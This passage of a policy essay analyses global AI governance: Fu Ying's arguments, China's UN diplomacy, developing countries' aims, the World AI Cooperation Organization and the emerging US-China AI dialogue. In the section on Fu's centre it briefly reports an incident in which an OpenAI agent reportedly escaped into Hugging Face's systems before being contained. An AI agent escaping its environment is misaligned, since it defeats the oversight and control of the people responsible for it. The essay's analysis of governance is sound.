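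Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło found that the diplomats kept using terms such as "fairness" and "people-centred development" without defining them, and said little about surveillance, data governance or enforcement. They call this deliberate "normative ambiguity". They argue that it lets China win support from developing countries without committing itself to legal standards, and that the UN suits this strategy because each state has one vote.

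The counts don't explain why the diplomats emphasised what they did. Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło did not analyse other countries' speeches, so their figures don't establish that Chinese diplomats are vaguer than other diplomats. The silence on surveillance and enforcement is more revealing, because a government that wanted strict rules would have to discuss both. Fu makes American obstruction central to her argument about AI risk, whereas the diplomats seldom linked AI to the West in the passages the study counted.

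The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, examined the AI capacity-building plan that Wang Yi launched at the UN in September 2024. It argued that China gains a more direct say over other countries' AI by supplying it. Its examples include an Arabic language model and a public cloud service from the Chinese company Huawei in Egypt, and a joint venture in Saudi Arabia with SenseTime, another Chinese firm. The group suggests that if other people build their software on cheap Chinese models, users abroad could end up having to respect the Communist Party's political limits.

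That could happen, but the examples show Chinese companies winning business, not Beijing censoring anyone. Egypt was also working with companies from other countries, and users can alter an open model. Dependence is the better-supported worry, and Cai and Guan share it. In Cambodia, they write, Chinese and Japanese companies are the main drivers of the AI market, so the government has very little room to regulate. They advise developing countries to insist on contracts that let them change supplier, whether the supplier is Chinese, American or European.

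### What developing countries wanted in 2026

Fu is right that many developing countries want to help write the rules. In Shanghai in July 2026, Cameroon's telecommunications minister, Minette Libom Li Likeng, said that these countries must no longer receive standards they had no say in setting, according to CGTN's *Global South seeks seat at AI governance table* (2026). A Chinese university co-hosted the session and a Chinese state broadcaster reported it, so the setting favoured that message.

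The AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first in the series held in a developing country, is a better test because India is China's rival. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that 86 countries and two international organisations signed the declaration, which explains the figure of 88 in other reports. ThePrint (2026) noted that the United States, China and Russia all signed. The declaration called for a fair sharing of AI's benefits but contained no concrete commitments, as critics of very large forums would have expected.

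The New Delhi summit also complicates Fu's account of who is excluding whom. She writes as though China and the developing countries were on the same side, but from New Delhi, China can look like one of two countries that already have too large a share of AI's benefits. Many participants hoped to stop those benefits from going mainly to "a handful of American and Chinese companies", according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) reported that India presented itself as a counterweight to both powers.

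Developing countries also want different things. Cai and Guan sort them into four types by capability and priorities. Most African states want AI for farming, health and schools. Southeast Asian governments prefer flexible regional guidelines. India, Brazil and the Gulf states seek influence or technology of their own, while small island states mostly adopt rules others have written. Africa has about 260 data centres, compared with 4,438 in the United States, and about 32% of Rwandans use the internet, while nearly everyone in the United Arab Emirates does. Cai and Guan base the types partly on estimates and their own judgement and discuss only about 22 countries and regions in detail, but the differences are too large for this to matter much.

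Cai and Guan conclude that developing countries will not soon form a united bloc. They also find that these countries have the most influence in forums whose decisions are least binding, such as the General Assembly, and the least over technical standards and export controls. A seat at the UN would not by itself change that. Cai and Guan therefore propose two measures that Fu does not mention. Every region would get a shared computing centre with at least 10,000 advanced processors, and each of the least developed countries would have three to five certified technical regulators within three years. The World Bank, regional development banks, UN agencies and the richer developing countries would set up a fund to help pay for this.

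In the meantime, Cai and Guan expect developing countries to cooperate in loose coalitions on particular subjects, such as affordable computing power or data in local languages. India, Brazil and South Africa have already issued a joint statement on AI and data. To explain why this could work, Cai and Guan borrow the idea of bringing together only as many countries as a task needs. The G7's defenders use the same idea to justify the G7.

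## Whether the United Nations or the two leading powers can make rules work

Fu also gives the United States and China a special role. In CISS's English text, she recalls telling Kissinger that AI would stay under control if the two countries could "work together with the rest of humanity". In *Horizons*, Fu writes that the two leading nations in AI "bear significant governance responsibilities". If they fail to cooperate, "humanity will pay the price", so countries with no power to settle the dispute would also suffer.

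Her two demands could fit together if Washington and Beijing agreed on a few limits and took them to the UN, where other states could amend and adopt them. But the two powers could also present a finished agreement, leaving other UN members little to do but sign it.

### Two powers first, or everyone at once

Rules drafted by two countries can evidently last for decades and still be resented, as happened with nuclear weapons. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of a treaty against the spread of these weapons to a disarmament committee in Geneva. Other governments won some changes, the UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty in 1968, and nearly every state has since joined. But the treaty recognises five nuclear powers and forbids everyone else to become one. India has never signed it, and China stayed out until 1992.

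Fu's texts tend to support the cooperative reading. She speaks of the two powers' responsibilities and never claims they have a right to decide for others. In *Horizons* she writes that neither can "monopolize global technological progress", and in 2020 she wrote that one or two countries could not solve the problem alone. Her centre's talks with Brookings, in which experts from two countries drafted norms that any army could adopt, suggest how the sequence might work.

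However, she never says in what order things should happen, and she gives other countries no way to reopen what the United States and China have agreed. If Washington and Beijing had spent two years negotiating a balanced text, an Ethiopian diplomat, for example, would find it hard to change any of it.

The Chinese government has the same difficulty. Wang Yi said in 2021 that international rules must be written by all. In October 2026, he told American visitors that China and the United States should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). In Xinhua's account, he did not explain how other countries would take part.

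### Kissinger's case for restraint

The best-known argument for starting with the two powers comes from Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher's book, *The Age of AI*. As Fu reports their argument, AI is far harder for outsiders to oversee than nuclear weapons. Making nuclear weapons leaves physical traces that help inspectors detect them, but anyone with a networked computer can develop or run an AI program. AI could also make an enemy's intentions harder to read, so a government might misread them and escalate by mistake.

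Kissinger and his co-authors think the two countries cannot fully trust each other but can reach some mutual understanding. They want talks at several levels, through which the two sides would at least develop a shared strategic vocabulary and learn each other's red lines. They think neither country should start a technological war at the frontier of innovation. In the long run, they want a framework for military AI more sophisticated than nuclear arms control.

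Their premise partly undermines the case for a deal between the American and Chinese governments, because such a deal could not stop people elsewhere. But companies need enormous data centres to train the most advanced models, and most of those companies are American or Chinese, so the two governments can restrain much of the training. They have far less control over how people use a model once a company publishes it for download. Other governments would have to police what people do with the copies, which is a better reason for bringing in "the rest of humanity" than any Fu gives.

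Fu shares the book's hopes but says its proposals do not reflect the US government's position. She asks both powers for "complementary and constructive attitudes" but doesn't say which AI projects China would limit in return for American restraint.

### The American objection to international control

The United States has rejected the UN half of Fu's position. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, told the Security Council in September 2025 that his government firmly opposed any attempt by international bodies to take centralised control of AI or govern it globally. Jiang Tianjiao and Jiang Junji (2026), two scholars at Fudan University, quote him in *以联合国为"主渠道"的全球人工智能治理进程* ("The UN as 'Main Channel' in Global AI Governance"). They write that the Trump administration believes central governance under the UN would slow innovation and hinder the spread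 of American values, and that it would rather lead by exporting American technology and standards.

Trump repeated the objection to Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, a few hours before he met Xi. He opposed "robust" regulation according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), but "globalist" regulation according to the Turkish text of Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026). He may therefore have been rejecting international rules or strict rules of any kind. He said the United States would not allow such rules, though he also called for care in managing the technology's "bad elements".

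Much of this objection concerns powers the UN doesn't have. Jiang and Jiang write that calling the UN the "main channel" does not give it exclusive authority. They want the UN to connect existing forums and align their norms, with the cooperation of governments and companies. But Washington has some reason to worry. China's 2023 initiative referred to an institution "to govern AI", and if most countries adopted a UN standard, American companies might have to follow it to sell in those countries.

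The United States' refusal weakens Fu's case more than any argument against it. Without US participation, the UN can still train officials and help poorer countries, but it can't limit what American laboratories build.

### What the UN has set up

The General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the technology's risks, opportunities and effects. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the UN forum where all member states can discuss policy, and it first met in Geneva in July 2026. *Guterres* (2026), from UN News, describes open discussions among governments and other interested groups but mentions no rules or commitments. In *Remarks by UN Secretary-General António Guterres on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres summed up the meeting's message as "technology must serve people, not the other way around". That principle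 is uncontroversial among governments and doesn't require companies to change anything.

Neither body covers military AI, the subject Fu has written about in most detail. Jiang and Jiang warn that if the UN deals only with civilian subjects, its members may never agree on more than the minimum. To reach consensus, they say, member states avoid discussing sensitive matters in depth. They also think the UN's work on AI is badly organised. In 2025, 53 UN entities reported 729 AI projects, 79% more than the year before, and no single department coordinates them.

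The UN's voluntary norms do have some influence. Nearly 100 countries have completed, started or planned an AI readiness assessment with UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency. Colombia's Constitutional Court cited UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics when it ruled on judges' use of generative AI.

The UN has also produced binding law in a related field. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a convention against cybercrime, which Jiang and Jiang call the only global "hard law" on digital matters. But states took five years to agree on the text after deciding to negotiate, which is longer than ChatGPT has existed.

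The UN may be most useful for now in capacity-building. Guterres said in July 2026 that more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a network to help developing countries, and that he would soon make recommendations for a global fund for AI. These plans depend more on money than on agreement between rivals, but the United States and its companies have much of it.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

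In the same month, China established its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). That is about 15% of the UN's membership. The founders include China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia and Laos. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) also lists Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon. None of these ten is in the G7.

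The agreement makes the new body an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. Its members promise to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter and to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Xinhua's summary mentions no power to issue binding rules, inspect laboratories or punish members.

The organisation is not part of the UN, which fits poorly with China's 2023 support for an institution under the UN. China Economic Review, summarising a report by the Chinese business magazine *Caixin*, described the launch as a push to shape governance "outside the United Nations system".

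Chinese officials see no contradiction between supporting the UN and creating the planned organisation. At the UN meeting that launched the Global Dialogue in September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu supported the UN as the main channel and hoped that the Dialogue and the planned organisation would promote each other (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting*, 2025). A year later the ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council much the same. He called the planned organisation an open platform, invited more countries to join it, and condemned exclusive "small circles" in technology.

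Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes this and his remark that "every nation needs a seat at the table", but omits what follows in the UN's automatic transcript, where Guterres says the table "is now being built through the Global Dialogue". Although he was polite about China's organisation, he was offering every nation a seat at the UN's own forum.

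Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, notes that some in Washington are more suspicious and see the organisation as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on the supply chains behind AI. If they are right, the organisation is part of the contest between the two powers, not a way out of it. Its open membership does distinguish it from a closed group, but a host can still do a great deal to set an open organisation's agenda.

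Whether such a body fits UN-centred governance will depend on what it does. If it runs training courses and shares computing power, it will do work that the General Assembly has asked governments to do, and its location should matter little. It would be a rival to the UN if China and the 28 other signatories agreed technical standards in Shanghai and presented them to the UN as settled.

Fu Ying's view of the organisation has to be inferred. She leaves it out of the list of Chinese initiatives in her *Horizons* essay, although China had proposed it before she finished writing. She would probably welcome it, because it admits countries regardless of their political system, as she asked of multilateralism in 2021.

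### Proposals for the US-China dialogue

The two governments also talk to each other directly, but their official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024 went badly. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and that the discussion drifted into trade. The governments held no further official dialogue on AI before Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start one.

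MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, want talks between the United States and China on AI to be modest. Officials and experts would compare how they test models for a short list of dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and how they reduce those dangers. Neither side would make its own precautions depend on the other's. The talks would not cover export controls, Chinese access to American models or any pressure on China to restrict its open-source models. As an example of a useful result, they cite the 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, something each government already wanted for its own reasons.

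In the Carnegie commentary *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) calls the same idea "AI safety in parallel". Both countries have reason to prevent a disaster at home, and each can learn from the other's methods. Sheehan would share a technique that made a rival's model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. He doesn't expect American officials to believe Chinese promises. But he argues that after several meetings they can usually tell whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk, and that without this information each country will assume the other is racing recklessly.

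This approach requires less of the two powers than Fu's does. In Paris she placed AI cooperation within the wider relationship and said that China advocated respect for each other's "core interests", a phrase Beijing uses for matters such as Taiwan. Cooperation on those terms could collapse over a dispute unrelated to AI, which parallel work has a better chance of surviving.

Sheehan's approach doesn't address the race between the two powers. A government that fears losing its lead won't slow down because a rival has shared a good test, and Sheehan accepts that his approach may not be enough. Brookings' proposed agenda also leaves out the hardest case, in which a Chinese company publishes a dangerous model and people everywhere download it. MacCarthy and Schonander propose discussing how to make open models more secure, but not whether companies should release them.

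Developing countries get little from either proposal. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest that the talks between the two powers could eventually grow into a network of specialists from many governments, but they insist that the network should never regulate anything. They would also keep China's new organisation separate.

Proposals from Fu's own centre are close to the American ones. Xiao, its deputy director, recommends that the two sides start with misuse by terrorists and criminals, then compare methods of testing and reporting failures. She also suggests emergency contact points. She describes a recent incident in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and a Chinese open-source model helped to contain it. Xiao is unusually frank about her own side, writing that Beijing had not yet publicly set out a clear agenda for the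 dialogue.

### What the two governments have agreed

China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September 2026 that China and the United States had held the first round of their AI dialogue as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This was an unpromising place to begin, because both American think tanks had advised against mixing AI safety with bargaining over chips.

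Xi's state visit to Washington that week produced more. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the two governments agreed to hold another round of talks in November and open a channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating. Jeffrey Prescott's commentary for Carnegie was much harsher. Its summary says the summit may be remembered as a "fatal blunder" in which both governments and the AI industry chose ceremony over action.

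The White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but two months later Xinhua was still using "artificial intelligence" when it quoted Xi. The two countries may therefore take some time to adopt Kissinger's shared vocabulary.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Xiao had asked both governments to avoid new restrictions just before talks, but on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department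 further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those it rents in foreign data centres.

The Shenzhen meeting may still have produced the most substantial understanding so far. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Fu has argued since 2020 that human commanders should keep the initiative, and the UN's new bodies can't discuss military AI.

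But Bessent first said "any military decisions" and later in the interview said "major" operations, which would leave smaller ones uncovered. The Chinese account is also less definite. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate on AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

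It is unclear whether the round of talks promised for November took place separately from the leaders' meeting. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The incident channel, as announced, connects only their two governments. If a runaway model threatened a third country's hospitals or power grid, that country would depend on Washington or Beijing to pass on the warning.
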